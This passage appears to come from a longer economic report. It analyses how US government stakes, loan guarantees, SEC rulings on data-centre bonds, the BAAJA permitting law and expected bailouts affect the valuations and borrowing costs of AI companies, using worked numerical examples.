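CBS News reported on 1 December 2026 that the Trump administration owned stakes in 41 private businesses. A month earlier, there were 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to 后. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July, with the Intel stake making up almost a third of that money.

The counts differ partly because they include different things. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once. It includes unused warrants and the government's "golden share" in US Steel, which carries veto rights but no ordinary claim on profits, so "owns a stake" only loosely describes some of these arrangements. The dashboard leaves out investments by the government's development bank, which Hillman includes.

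Few of the companies the government has invested in have much effect on the valuations of AI developers. The deals include 14 in chips, at least 16 in metals, minerals and other raw materials, and nine in quantum computing, an early-stage technology to which the government has committed about $2 billion. Half of that goes to Anderon, an IBM company that plans to make quantum processors. The chip deals include $150 million for xLight, which develops lasers for chipmaking. These sums can decide whether a small company survives, but a $30 billion portfolio spread over dozens of firms does little directly to support valuations in a sector worth trillions.

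Government stakes in the leading AI companies could involve much larger sums. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. At its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be worth $62.5 billion, more than twice the cost of the entire portfolio. This is only an offer, and its effect would depend on the terms. If OpenAI gave the government new shares for nothing, the other owners would keep 95% of the company, so its total value would have to rise by about 5.3%, or $66 billion, for them to break even.

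It may be reasonable to expect that much from government goodwill, because the wider chip tax credit that OpenAI asked for could cost the Treasury $70 billion a year or more. OpenAI would get only part of that money, but would receive it every year. A government with a 5% stake would also have a financial reason to grant the credit.

A US government stake in Nvidia is still only talk. Trump told the New York Post on 24 November that he had thought about it but not brought it up with the company. White House officials have since said that people should take the idea seriously, according to *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody has said how large the stake would be or how the government would pay for it.

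With Intel, the government could use grants it already owed. Primack argues that the government has a different kind of leverage over Nvidia, after Trump played a part in reinstating Huang as chief executive. After its shares fell on 20 November, Nvidia was worth about $3.1 trillion, so buying a 1% stake for cash at that price would cost the government $31 billion, about as much as all 43 earlier deals together. The same percentage stake as it took in Intel would cost about $300 billion. If Nvidia handed over shares under pressure instead, its other shareholders would bear the cost, and the news could lower the share price as easily as raise it.

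A change of government may not end the policy. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives, with the 2028 election in mind, are considering how to use such stakes for their own goals.

### State funds elsewhere

Gulf states have bought into US AI developers through ordinary funding rounds, alongside private investors. OpenAI's November round, which included MGX of Abu Dhabi, valued the company at less than it had first sought, so any support the state-backed money gave the price was not enough to close the gap.

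Anthropic's funding rounds also included state investors. The Qatar Investment Authority joined its $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX joined its $30 billion round in February 2026, which GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led with one other investor. Lead investors normally negotiate the price, so a state fund helped set that round's post-money valuation of $380 billion. Nine months later, buyers on the stock exchange valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion or more. This is the opposite of the opening example, because private buyers were soon willing to pay over three times what the state fund had paid. Those buyers may have overpaid, but a state buyer wasn't keeping the price up.

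State funds could still affect prices by adding to the money available. If a company wants $30 billion and private investors will provide only $20 billion at its asking price, it has to lower the price or raise less. A sovereign fund that provides the last $10 billion supports the valuation even if it pays the same price as other investors. Companies seldom publish the bids they turned down, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

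China set up a national AI fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion). The fund has reportedly bought shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's leading AI developers. A state buyer probably influences prices more in China than in the United States, because US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI, which leaves fewer rival bidders. But Chinese technology companies and private funds also compete for these shares. The state's effect on either company's valuation depends on what those investors would have paid in the same round.

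### Share prices after the announcement

US-listed companies offer better evidence, since their shares trade every day. Many jumped when the government announced a stake and then fell back.

| Company | First rise | Later |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials (rare earths) | more than 150% in five weeks from July 2025 | down nearly 27% since then, by late August 2026 |
| Trilogy Metals (mineral exploration) | from $2.09 to $10.60 within days in October 2025 | $3.62 in late August 2026 |
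| USA Rare Earth | more than 80% in five trading days in early 2026 | lost the whole gain after about three weeks |
| Intel | from about $25 to $37 by early October 2025 | about $95 in late October 2026, down from about $141 |

*Bilden spricker* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Yahoo Finance tally from September in which 14 of 17 listed government holdings traded below their price on the day after the deal. *白宫“投资组合”只是一时风光！入股公司股价已回吐过半涨幅* (马, 2026) reports that 11 of the 17 were also below their average price over the ten trading days before the announcement. Intel was one of the exceptions, trading at more than four times its price at the time of the deal, so judging the policy by Intel alone would make its results look much better than they are.

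The tally dates from three weeks before the Nasdaq's record, so a general fall in technology shares cannot explain the losses. But a drop in metal prices might explain some of the losses in mining shares.

Leaks make it hard to choose a starting date for measuring how a government purchase affects a share price. In September 2025, shares in Lithium Americas, a Canadian company developing a large mine in Nevada, rose more than 95% in one day after Reuters reported that the government might want up to 10% of the company (*Lithium Americas shares soar 95% on Trump stake report*). They rose another 23% about a week later, when the company announced the actual deal (Scheyder, 2025, *US government takes 5% stakes in Lithium Americas and joint venture*). A study that began on the day of the announcement would miss most of the rise. Some traders also try to guess the next purchase before any report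 appears, so part of the effect may come even earlier.

The government's stake is rarely the only news in a deal, so other terms may explain some of the rise in the share price. The government wanted its share of Lithium Americas in return for changing the terms of a $2.3 billion loan, and investors may have been reacting to the loan. Trilogy's deal came with approval for an Alaskan road that the company needed to reach its mining claims, and road access makes a mine more valuable whoever owns the shares.

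The effect of a government stake is also hard to measure because the government does not choose companies at random. It looks for businesses whose products have become strategically important, and investors might have bid up some of them anyway. It also bought into Intel when the company was struggling, and struggling companies sometimes recover without help. Comparing the portfolio with the whole market would therefore mix the effect of the stake with the reasons for choosing the company.

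Economists deal with part of this through an event study, which compares a share's return with the return one would expect from its usual relationship to the market. Leaving out a small constant, the calculation is:

abnormal return = the share's return − (beta × the market's return)

Beta measures how much a share usually moves when the market moves. If a share with a beta of 1.5 rises 20% while the market rises 3%, its abnormal return is 20% − 4.5%, or 15.5%. A good study of the US stakes would start before the first leak, compare the shares with an index of similar companies, and follow them for months to see whether the gain lasted. A lasting gain would be consistent with higher expected cash flows or a continuing belief that the government will help, while a gain that disappeared within weeks would look more like investor excitement.

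The press tallies don't include these adjustments. Even with them, it would be hard to draw firm conclusions from so few companies. If each share's return typically varies by 80 percentage points a year, the average of 17 independent shares still varies by about 19 points, so an average abnormal gain of 30% over a year could easily be luck. Shares in the same industry tend to move together, which makes the average vary even more. The short-term jumps are too large and too frequent to dismiss, but the evidence for a lasting effect is weak outside Intel, and Intel's gain has several other explanations.

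### Should the government own shares at all?

Supporters of the stakes mostly cite national security. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips and that China dominates the refining of rare earths. Private investors may be unwilling to pay for factories that compete with subsidised foreign rivals, even if the country would badly need those factories in a crisis. The government might then intend to pay more than the best private bid, because it is paying for a benefit that other shareholders do not receive.

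Supporters also want the public to share in the gains. A grant earns the Treasury nothing directly if the company prospers, while the Intel shares have more than quadrupled in value. This is a strong argument for taking shares in exchange for a grant, but a weaker one for buying shares at the market price, since taxpayers then take on the same risk as any other investor. The Intel profit is also unrealized, and selling 433 million shares quickly would lower their price.

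CSIS adds that a stake shows private investors which companies the country regards as strategic, which may attract more capital. Its main example is the more than $450 billion of private investment in US chipmaking since the CHIPS Act of 2022. Much of that came before the government took any stakes, so it is better evidence that grants and tax credits attract capital. Investors may also wrongly conclude from a stake that the government will not let the company fail, although a passive 10% holding includes no such promise.

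In a poll of finance economists described in the Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner*, 67% agreed that US government stakes measurably harm corporate performance, and more than 80% agreed that they substantially harm corporate governance. Both figures are weighted by the economists' confidence in their answers. Campbell Harvey of Duke University thought government ownership was generally a bad idea but called the Intel deal the "least worst option", given the risk of relying on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought that small, non-voting stakes did not measurably undermine governance, but that the possibility of meddling was harmful.

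The economists were judging how companies perform, not how their shares move on the day of a deal. If the majority is right, a government stake lowers a firm's fundamental value unless public orders or other favours offset the harm. Investors who bid up the share price would then be either mistaken or betting on those favours.

Owning shares in these companies also means that the government gains when the shares rise, while it still regulates the companies, buys from them and decides which of their products they may export. Trump regularly points to Intel's share price as proof that the government's deal with the company worked. Presenting the share price as its own achievement will make it harder for the government to take decisions that lower the price.

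## How public loans, guarantees and looser rules cheapen AI debt

A government has to pay for shares when it buys them, but it can guarantee a loan without spending anything upfront. Data centres are financed largely with borrowed money, so a guarantee can determine whether a project goes ahead.

### How a data centre borrows

A developer typically sets up a separate company to own the site, finds a tenant, and borrows against the agreed rent. Banks often lend the money for construction, and the developer can repay them by selling bonds once the building earns rent. Dechert's *SEC Staff Grants No Action Relief to Direct Issuance Data Center* (2026) describes one common arrangement, in which the company that owns the data centre issues the bonds and pays bondholders from its net operating income, which is rent minus running costs.

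Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and brings in $80 million a year after running costs and money set aside to replace worn-out equipment. The developer borrows $800 million and puts in $200 million of its own. At 6% interest, it pays lenders $48 million a year and keeps $32 million, a 16% return on its own money. At 9%, it pays $72 million and keeps $8 million, a 4% return. That is less than it could earn on US government bonds, so a sensible developer would not build.

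Lenders charge more when they doubt they will be repaid, so the interest rate falls when someone with strong credit promises to cover losses. Companies already make such promises. In October 2025 investors lent about $27 billion, at 6.58%, to a company that owns Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta can leave after a few years, but it agreed to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it left and the site had lost value. A government can make similar promises for borrowers with much weaker credit than Meta's.

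### A guarantee as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, however little it is worth by then. A loan guarantee gives lenders this right. Suppose a borrower owes D and its assets turn out to be worth V. Without a guarantee, the lender receives whichever is smaller. With one, the lender always receives D, and the state pays the difference:

state's payment = D − V if V is less than D, and otherwise nothing

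This is the payoff of a put option on the borrower's assets with a fixed price of D. In 1977, the economist Robert Merton used this equivalence to price loan guarantees with the mathematics of share options. A guarantee is therefore worth more when the value of the assets is harder to predict, so a free guarantee helps the riskiest borrowers most.

Take a one-year loan with a 15% chance of default. After a default the lender recovers 40% of what the borrower owes. Safe government bonds pay 4%, and the lender is satisfied with the same expected return. If it charges an interest rate r, then for each dollar lent it expects

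0.85 × (1 + r) + 0.15 × 0.40 × (1 + r) = 0.91 × (1 + r)

This equals $1.04 when r is 14.3%. With a full guarantee the lender takes no risk and can charge 4%.

Now suppose the project can afford to pay only 10%. The lender would expect 0.91 × $1.10, or $1.001, which is a return of 0.1%. Nobody would lend on those terms with safe bonds paying 4%. If the state guarantees the loan, the lender will provide the money at 4%, and the project goes ahead. For $100 lent, and assuming that a failed project still yields the same $44 (40% of $110), the outcomes are:

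| | Success (85%) | Failure (15%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project produces | $110 | $44 | $100.10 |
| Lender receives | $104 | $104 | $104.00 |
| Owners keep | $6 | $0 | $5.10 |
| State pays | $0 | $60 | $9.00 |

The expected public cost is $9 for every $100 lent. Of that, $5.10 goes to the project's owners, and the other $3.90 covers the amount by which the project is expected to return less than safe bonds would have.

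If the state charged a fee for the guarantee that covered the expected loss, most of the subsidy would disappear and this project could no longer afford to borrow. That fee would still be too low, because loans to one industry tend to fail together. If the state guaranteed $100 billion of these loans, it would expect to lose $9 billion, but it would lose $60 billion if they all failed in the same slump. Under US budget rules, cost estimates for federal loans and guarantees include expected losses but no charge for this risk. The Congressional Budget Office has long published alternative estimates that include such a charge, which are usually higher.

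Private lenders can also be too cautious. If the true chance of default were 5%, the 10% loan would have an expected return of 6.7%, and a guarantee would get a worthwhile project built. The US Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and the company repaid it early. The department also guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011.

When the government guarantees a loan, the lender has little reason to check whether the data centre will find customers. Lenders normally charge risky projects more interest as doubts grow, which stops some construction. Projects with guaranteed loans can keep ordering chips after unprotected lenders would have stopped funding them, which helps suppliers such as Nvidia.

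### The "backstop" remark

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its computing. She said "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", would lower the company's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against its assets. OpenAI had by then committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, and expected to end the year with annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion.

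Friar was right about the economics of a guarantee. With one, the developer in the first example might borrow $950 million at 5%. Each year it would pay $47.5 million in interest and keep $32.5 million, a 65% return on its own $50 million. It would also have much less to lose if the project failed.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

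OpenAI had asked for guarantees for other companies, though. In his letter requesting a wider chip tax credit, Lehane also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain. Altman distinguished helping the country build chip plants from rescuing OpenAI. The two do differ in who receives the money, but a guarantee for a company that makes chips or transformers can still make OpenAI's data centres cheaper.

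Sacks had ruled out rescuing a developer, but in the same statement he said that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier, and it later supported both. Investors may still have expected a rescue, since they can believe in an unwritten guarantee even after officials deny it.

### Public loans for power plants and grids

Most of the known public lending connected to data centres goes to electricity companies. On 18 November 2025, less than two weeks after Sacks's statement, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation, which is restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the plant's electricity for 20 years, to match the power its data centres use.

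The loan probably did not decide whether the reactor would restart. Constellation had announced the project more than a year earlier, at an expected cost of about $1.6 billion, and its customer, Microsoft, had excellent credit. If the government charges one percentage point less than private lenders would, Constellation saves $10 million a year, which is useful to its shareholders but tiny compared with Microsoft's spending on AI.

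In October 2025 the department had also guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by the utility American Electric Power, to upgrade about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states. The company estimated that this would save its customers $275 million in financing costs. In February 2026 the department announced $26.5 billion of loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power for power plants, grid upgrades and other projects. Georgia is one of the country's fastest-growing data-centre markets, but these utilities also supply millions of homes and ordinary businesses.

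Regulators generally make utilities pass lower interest costs on to customers, so AI companies get only part of the saving. They may gain more from having enough electricity. However, a utility could borrow to build plants and lines for data centres that never open or soon close, and its remaining customers would have to help repay the debt. Taxpayers would lose money only if the utility failed to repay.

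### Bonds outside the securitisation rules

Governments can also make borrowing cheaper without lending or guaranteeing anything. In July 2026, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed that certain data-centre bonds fall outside the rules for asset-backed securities. News of the decision spread in August, and press reports often called it an exemption.

The most important of these rules is risk retention. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders made bad mortgages, packaged them into bonds and sold them, leaving the losses with the buyers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required companies that sell asset-backed securities to keep some of the risk, normally at least 5%. Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026) reports that issuers of data-center bonds are also exempt from disclosure requirements that apply to similar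 deals.

SEC staff agreed on 29 July that data centre securitisations fall outside the Dodd-Frank risk retention rules, after the law firm Latham & Watkins asked about them on 23 July, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. The staff reasoned that the rules cover bonds backed by "self-liquidating" financial assets, which turn into cash over time, as a mortgage does when the homeowner repays it. A data centre, by contrast, is a business that has to keep operating. The staff's letter gives their reading of the law but states that it has no legal force, so it does not bind courts. It also leaves out some deals, and Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026) warns that mortgage-backed bonds with a single property and borrower still need separate analysis.

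The definition has little to do with how risky the bonds are. With a mortgage that is repaid every month, the debt shrinks each year, but most of a data centre's debt may still be outstanding when the bonds fall due, and the owner then has to borrow again or sell. Both will be difficult if AI demand has fallen by then. Supporters can answer that a data centre's owner, unlike a bank that sells all of its mortgages, loses its own money before the bondholders lose anything.

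Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) argues that the SEC guidance reduces the cost of financing data centres. Issuers had voluntarily followed some securitization rules since 2018 because they were unsure whether they had to. According to CRE Daily's *SEC Loosens Securitization Rules for Data Center Bonds*, Latham lawyer Kevin Fingeret said compliance had pushed operators into ownership structures that weakened their credit ratings. Latham represents the industry, and neither account gives a figure for the saving.

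A rough calculation suggests that requiring a company to keep some of its own bonds raises its borrowing costs only modestly. Suppose a company issues $1 billion of bonds at 6% and has to keep $50 million of them. If its own money costs 12%, keeping the bonds costs it an extra 6% of $50 million, or $3 million a year. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to the cost of the $950 million it raises. By comparison, the guarantee in the earlier example cut the interest rate by more than 10 percentage points.

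Small savings can matter when companies borrow on this scale. About two weeks after the letter, Nvidia announced $500 billion of AI infrastructure financing with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others, though nothing shows that the letter made the plan possible. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, worry less about the price of the bonds than about who will own them, because the change makes risky AI debt easier to sell throughout the financial system. If pension funds and insurers hold more of it, a fall in AI valuations would hurt more people and put governments under more pressure to step in.

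### BAAJA and the wait for power

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) became law on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December. The law shortens permitting for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to withdraw permits, according to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. Although the text is mostly about other things, Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because electricity is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

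Faster permits can raise the value of a data centre without lowering the interest rate on its debt. Suppose $1 billion of servers will earn $250 million a year for six years. At a 10% discount rate, those earnings are worth $1.09 billion, about $89 million more than the servers cost. If the building has no electricity for the first year, and the servers still become outdated on the same date, the remaining earnings are worth $862 million, a loss of $138 million. Delays also matter to lenders, because a data centre without power earns nothing to repay them.

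Companies can avoid some of that loss by ordering servers later, and the law will not speed up every project equally. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that no single federal permit requirement applies to all the energy projects that serve data centres. State or local objections may still delay a project.

BAAJA would also make data centres pay all of their associated transmission costs, according to its four sponsors (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). Senator Martin Heinrich's office put the industry's contribution at about $55 billion over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The extra cost averages $3.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of expected US spending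 on AI in 2026. Many developers would be willing to pay that to get power a year sooner.

The industry may even have expected to pay for power lines. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026), a campaigner's attack on the bill, lists three demands that a coalition supporting data centres had made to Congress. One was faster approval of power lines, with the costs assigned to the customers who benefit.

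Some data centres may escape the charge. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed another bill, S. 5848, which would exempt those that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or similar services. Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the wording might cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT, but called the effect uncertain. The House will probably vote on the bill on 8 December, and it needs a two-thirds majority to pass.

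### Overt and covert bailouts

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call BAAJA a covert bailout. They take the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who classified bailouts after many US savings-and-loan institutions, a kind of mortgage lender, collapsed in the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a business in trouble direct support, such as cash or a credit guarantee. A covert bailout props up such a business through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, while hiding its purpose and beneficiaries.

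BAAJA loosens rules that hinder AI companies, and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are right that a government can help an industry without giving it money. They also see the law as one of a series of favours, along with the SEC letter and public contracts. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) points out that supporters who claimed the law would not help data centres at all were wrong.

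The law fits the rest of the definition poorly. Its sponsors introduced it on 30 September (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026), six days before the Nasdaq reached its record high. Some AI companies were losing money at the time, but investors were still eager to fund them. Congress had also been debating versions of permitting reform for decades. Politics can explain the rush to pass the bill in November, since Democrats were about to take control of the House and most of them opposed it. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer mention the same deadline but think the industry was using it to secure protection.

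The sponsors talked openly about data centres as beneficiaries from the start, and opponents focused their campaign on them. Many others would benefit too, as the U.S. Senate's *Substitute Amendment to Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) includes parts on nuclear licensing, clean water permits, endangered species and the power grid. Lowman (2026), in *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill*, defends it as a major climate and affordability law and calls the attacks misguided.

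A broad law could still hide a bailout, and a government might prefer one for that reason. But helping an industry is not enough to make a law a bailout, just as building a motorway that helps lorry companies does not bail them out. The most useful way to tell a bailout from ordinary help is to ask whether the public takes on losses that would otherwise fall on the firm's owners or lenders. BAAJA does not directly shift these losses to the public, so a data centre that gets its permit quickly but finds no customers will still default on its loans.

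The SEC letter also fails that test, because it lets private investors buy the risk without making the public bear it. A full loan guarantee passes once the borrower is in trouble. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe another measure that comes closer to passing than BAAJA does. On 12 November, while AI shares were falling, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. If an AI developer no longer has to compensate the victims of a hack that its model carried out, the victims bear a loss that the developer's shareholders would have borne. The White House presented the change as an update to old rules, and the timing alone does not prove that it was meant to support share prices.

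## How the expectation of a rescue enters share prices

An implicit guarantee can hold up a company's share price even when officials deny that help is coming, as they did after OpenAI's "backstop" remark in 2025. The amount it adds depends on how likely investors think the company is to get into trouble and to be rescued.

### The price of a possible rescue

Let q be the chance that a firm gets into serious trouble, and p the chance that the government then rescues it. A share is worth U if the firm succeeds, D if it fails without help and F if the government rescues it. An investor who cares only about the average outcome will pay

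price = (1 − q)U + q[(1 − p)D + pF]

A share in an AI firm might be worth $100 if the firm succeeds, $20 if it fails without a rescue and $60 if it fails and the government rescues it. If the chance of failure is 30%, investors who rule out a rescue will pay 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $20, or $76. If they think a rescue would be 50% likely after a failure, they will pay $82. If an election or a speech then persuades them that the chance of a rescue is only 10%, the price will drop by about 6%, to $77.20, even though the firm's customers and costs have not changed.

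The expected rescue adds q × p × (F − D) to the price, which is $6 when p is 50%. Whether that $6 is overvaluation depends on whether investors have judged the odds correctly. If the chance that the government would step in really is 50%, the share is worth $82 to shareholders, although taxpayers provide part of that value. If the true chance is 10%, the share is overvalued by $4.80.

News about a rescue has little effect on share prices when investors think trouble is unlikely. The same change in their estimate of p lowers the price by less than 1% if q is 5%, but by 15% if q is 60%. Investors might therefore ignore a minister's remark during a boom and react strongly to the same remark in a slump.

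A rescue can also save a firm without saving its shareholders. In 2009 the US Treasury took about 60% of General Motors to bring it out of bankruptcy, and the old shareholders ended up with almost nothing, according to Fortune. If investors expect an AI firm's shareholders to be treated similarly, F might be $25 instead of $60, and an even chance of a rescue would add only 75 cents to the share price. Lenders may still do well out of such a rescue. If they expect to, they will charge the firm less interest beforehand, which benefits its shareholders. Suppliers such as Nvidia can also gain, even if they never need rescuing.

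### Why investors doubt a refusal

A government could try to remove the expectation of a rescue from share prices by promising never to rescue the firms. The difficulty is time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best policy to announce may no longer be the best to follow once people have acted on the announcement.

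Suppose an AI collapse would cost the country $500 billion without a rescue and $200 billion with one. If firms expect a rescue, they borrow heavily and the chance of a collapse is 10%, so the expected cost is $20 billion. If they believe the government will refuse, they borrow less and the chance falls to 3%, so the expected cost is $15 billion. The government therefore does better by promising to refuse. But if a collapse happens anyway, breaking the promise saves the country $300 billion. Firms and their lenders can foresee this, so they ignore the promise, the firms borrow heavily, and the chance of a collapse stays at 10%.

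The US government changed course this quickly in September 2008. It let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. On 29 September the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan for the banks, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8%. Few market events have isolated news about p as well as that vote, although banks in Europe were also failing that day. The House passed a revised plan four days later, but the index lost another 18% over the following week.

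Governments can make a refusal to rescue firms more believable by limiting their own powers. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans through programmes open to many borrowers, rather than ones set up for a single failing company. This makes it harder to rescue one AI developer, but still allows help for a whole industry.

### Failing together

If governments rescue industries but not single firms, each firm is safer taking the same risks as its competitors. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole analysed this in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), where moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. In their model, banks choose how much short-term debt to take on, and the central bank can help them in a crisis by cutting interest rates. A cut helps every borrower and distorts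 the rest of the economy, so it is worth making only if many banks are in trouble at once.

The expectation of a rescue can make heavy borrowing more profitable on average than caution. Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of a good year and a 20% chance of a bad one. If it is cautious, it earns $8 billion in a good year and breaks even in a bad one, for an average of $6.4 billion. If it borrows heavily, it earns $12 billion in a good year and loses $30 billion in a bad one, for an average of $3.6 billion. But if a rescue would cut the loss to $5 billion, heavy borrowing earns an average of $8.6 billion.

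When its competitors are cautious, the firm should be cautious too, because it would fail alone and get no help. When they all borrow heavily, a bad year hurts everyone and a rescue becomes likely, and staying cautious costs the firm $2.2 billion a year. Each firm only has to look at what the others are doing, so they do not need to conspire.

David Sacks argues that others would replace a failed AI developer. That is a good reason not to rescue a single company, but it does not apply if several fail together, which is a real possibility because the companies depend on each other. Nvidia, for example, has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). AI companies were on course to issue more than $600 billion of debt in 2026, about ten times as much as in 2024, according to 东方财富网's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火* (2026).

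None of this proves that AI firms are borrowing together because they expect a government to rescue them if they all fail at once. Nvidia has an ordinary commercial reason to help its customers grow, and companies racing for the same market would borrow at the same time anyway. The model also fits banks better, because their short-term lenders can all withdraw their money within days. Many data-centre loans run for years, so an AI slump might unfold slowly enough for a government to let some firms fail and see the effects before deciding whether to rescue others.

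Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested on 2 November that the industry could rescue itself. He said cash-rich companies could buy or lend to the weaker ones, whose shares and debt they already hold, 东方财富网 reports. That could work for a single neocloud, but it would be much harder in a general slump, when the rescuers' own shares would be falling and most of the big builders were already spending more than their operations brought in.

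### Evidence from banks and the Federal Reserve

US banks provide the clearest evidence that investors pay more for shares in companies they expect the government to rescue. In September 1984 a senior bank regulator told Congress that the largest banks were too big to fail, and the Wall Street Journal printed a list of 11. The announcement brought those banks no money, but Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990) that their shares rose about 1.3% more than the market's movement would explain, while banks left off the list lost value.

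In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (2016), Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh looked for rescue expectations in the price of put options, which insure investors against a fall in share prices. They compared the cost of insuring an index of US financial shares with the cost of insuring each firm in it separately. When the firms' shares start to fall together, insurance on the index should become relatively more expensive. During the crisis of 2007–2009 it became relatively cheaper, and the gap between the two costs grew to about four times its earlier level. They attribute this to investors expecting the government to let single banks fail but prevent a collapse of the whole sector, the kind of rescue that Farhi and Tirole describe.

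A central bank can also support shares without rescuing any particular company. Investors speak of a "Fed put" when they expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates after a fall in the market, as if the Fed had given them a put option on their shares. In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that since the mid-1990s, poor share returns had predicted rate cuts better than the standard economic data releases did.

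They also searched the records of the Fed's meetings for discussions of the stock market and found that policymakers mainly worried that households would spend less after losing money on shares. To a lesser extent, policymakers treated falling prices as a sign of where the economy was heading. The Fed therefore seems to have been protecting the economy rather than shareholders, but a rate cut helps shareholders whatever its purpose.

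This shows that the Fed responds to share prices, but not that investors price in the response beforehand. In *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle* (2019), the same two economists and Adair Morse found that since 1994 US shares had earned their entire average gain over Treasury bills in alternate weeks, counted from the Fed's scheduled meetings. They linked the pattern to news that Fed policy was more generous than expected. Investors had not fully priced in the Fed's help if such news kept surprising them.

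Investors had less reason to expect a rescue from the Fed in late 2026, because inflation was above the Fed's 2% target. Even during the sell-off of 20 November, they treated a rate rise at the December meeting as nearly certain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). 马 reports that Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, was open to raising rates at several meetings in a row. The Fed can cut rates more easily when inflation is low, as it was for most of the period that Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen studied.

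### The midterm elections

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested how political news affects AI shares. Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Nevada, Georgia and Michigan, according to 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026). Most Democrats were less friendly to the industry than the Trump administration was, so investors might have concluded that a rescue was less likely.

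*Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 gained 1.6% and the Dow 3% on 4 November, helped by a fall of more than 8% in the price of oil. But on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.52%, the S&P 500 fell 4.36%, and Nvidia fell 9.18%, losing $447 billion of its value.

The Nasdaq's fall is close to the 6% drop in the example, but a smaller chance of rescue is only one possible cause. Even if investors still see an even chance of a rescue, the $82 share also falls to $77.20 if the chance of trouble rises from 30% to 38%, or if the share's value if the firm succeeds drops from $100 to about $93.

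Investors had reasons to revise both of those numbers. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Fewer data centres would reduce chip sales. Rising interest rates had already made it harder for the smaller firms to raise money, and many investors doubted that the industry's enormous spending would pay off. None of the analysts quoted in the article mentions the loss of an expected rescue.

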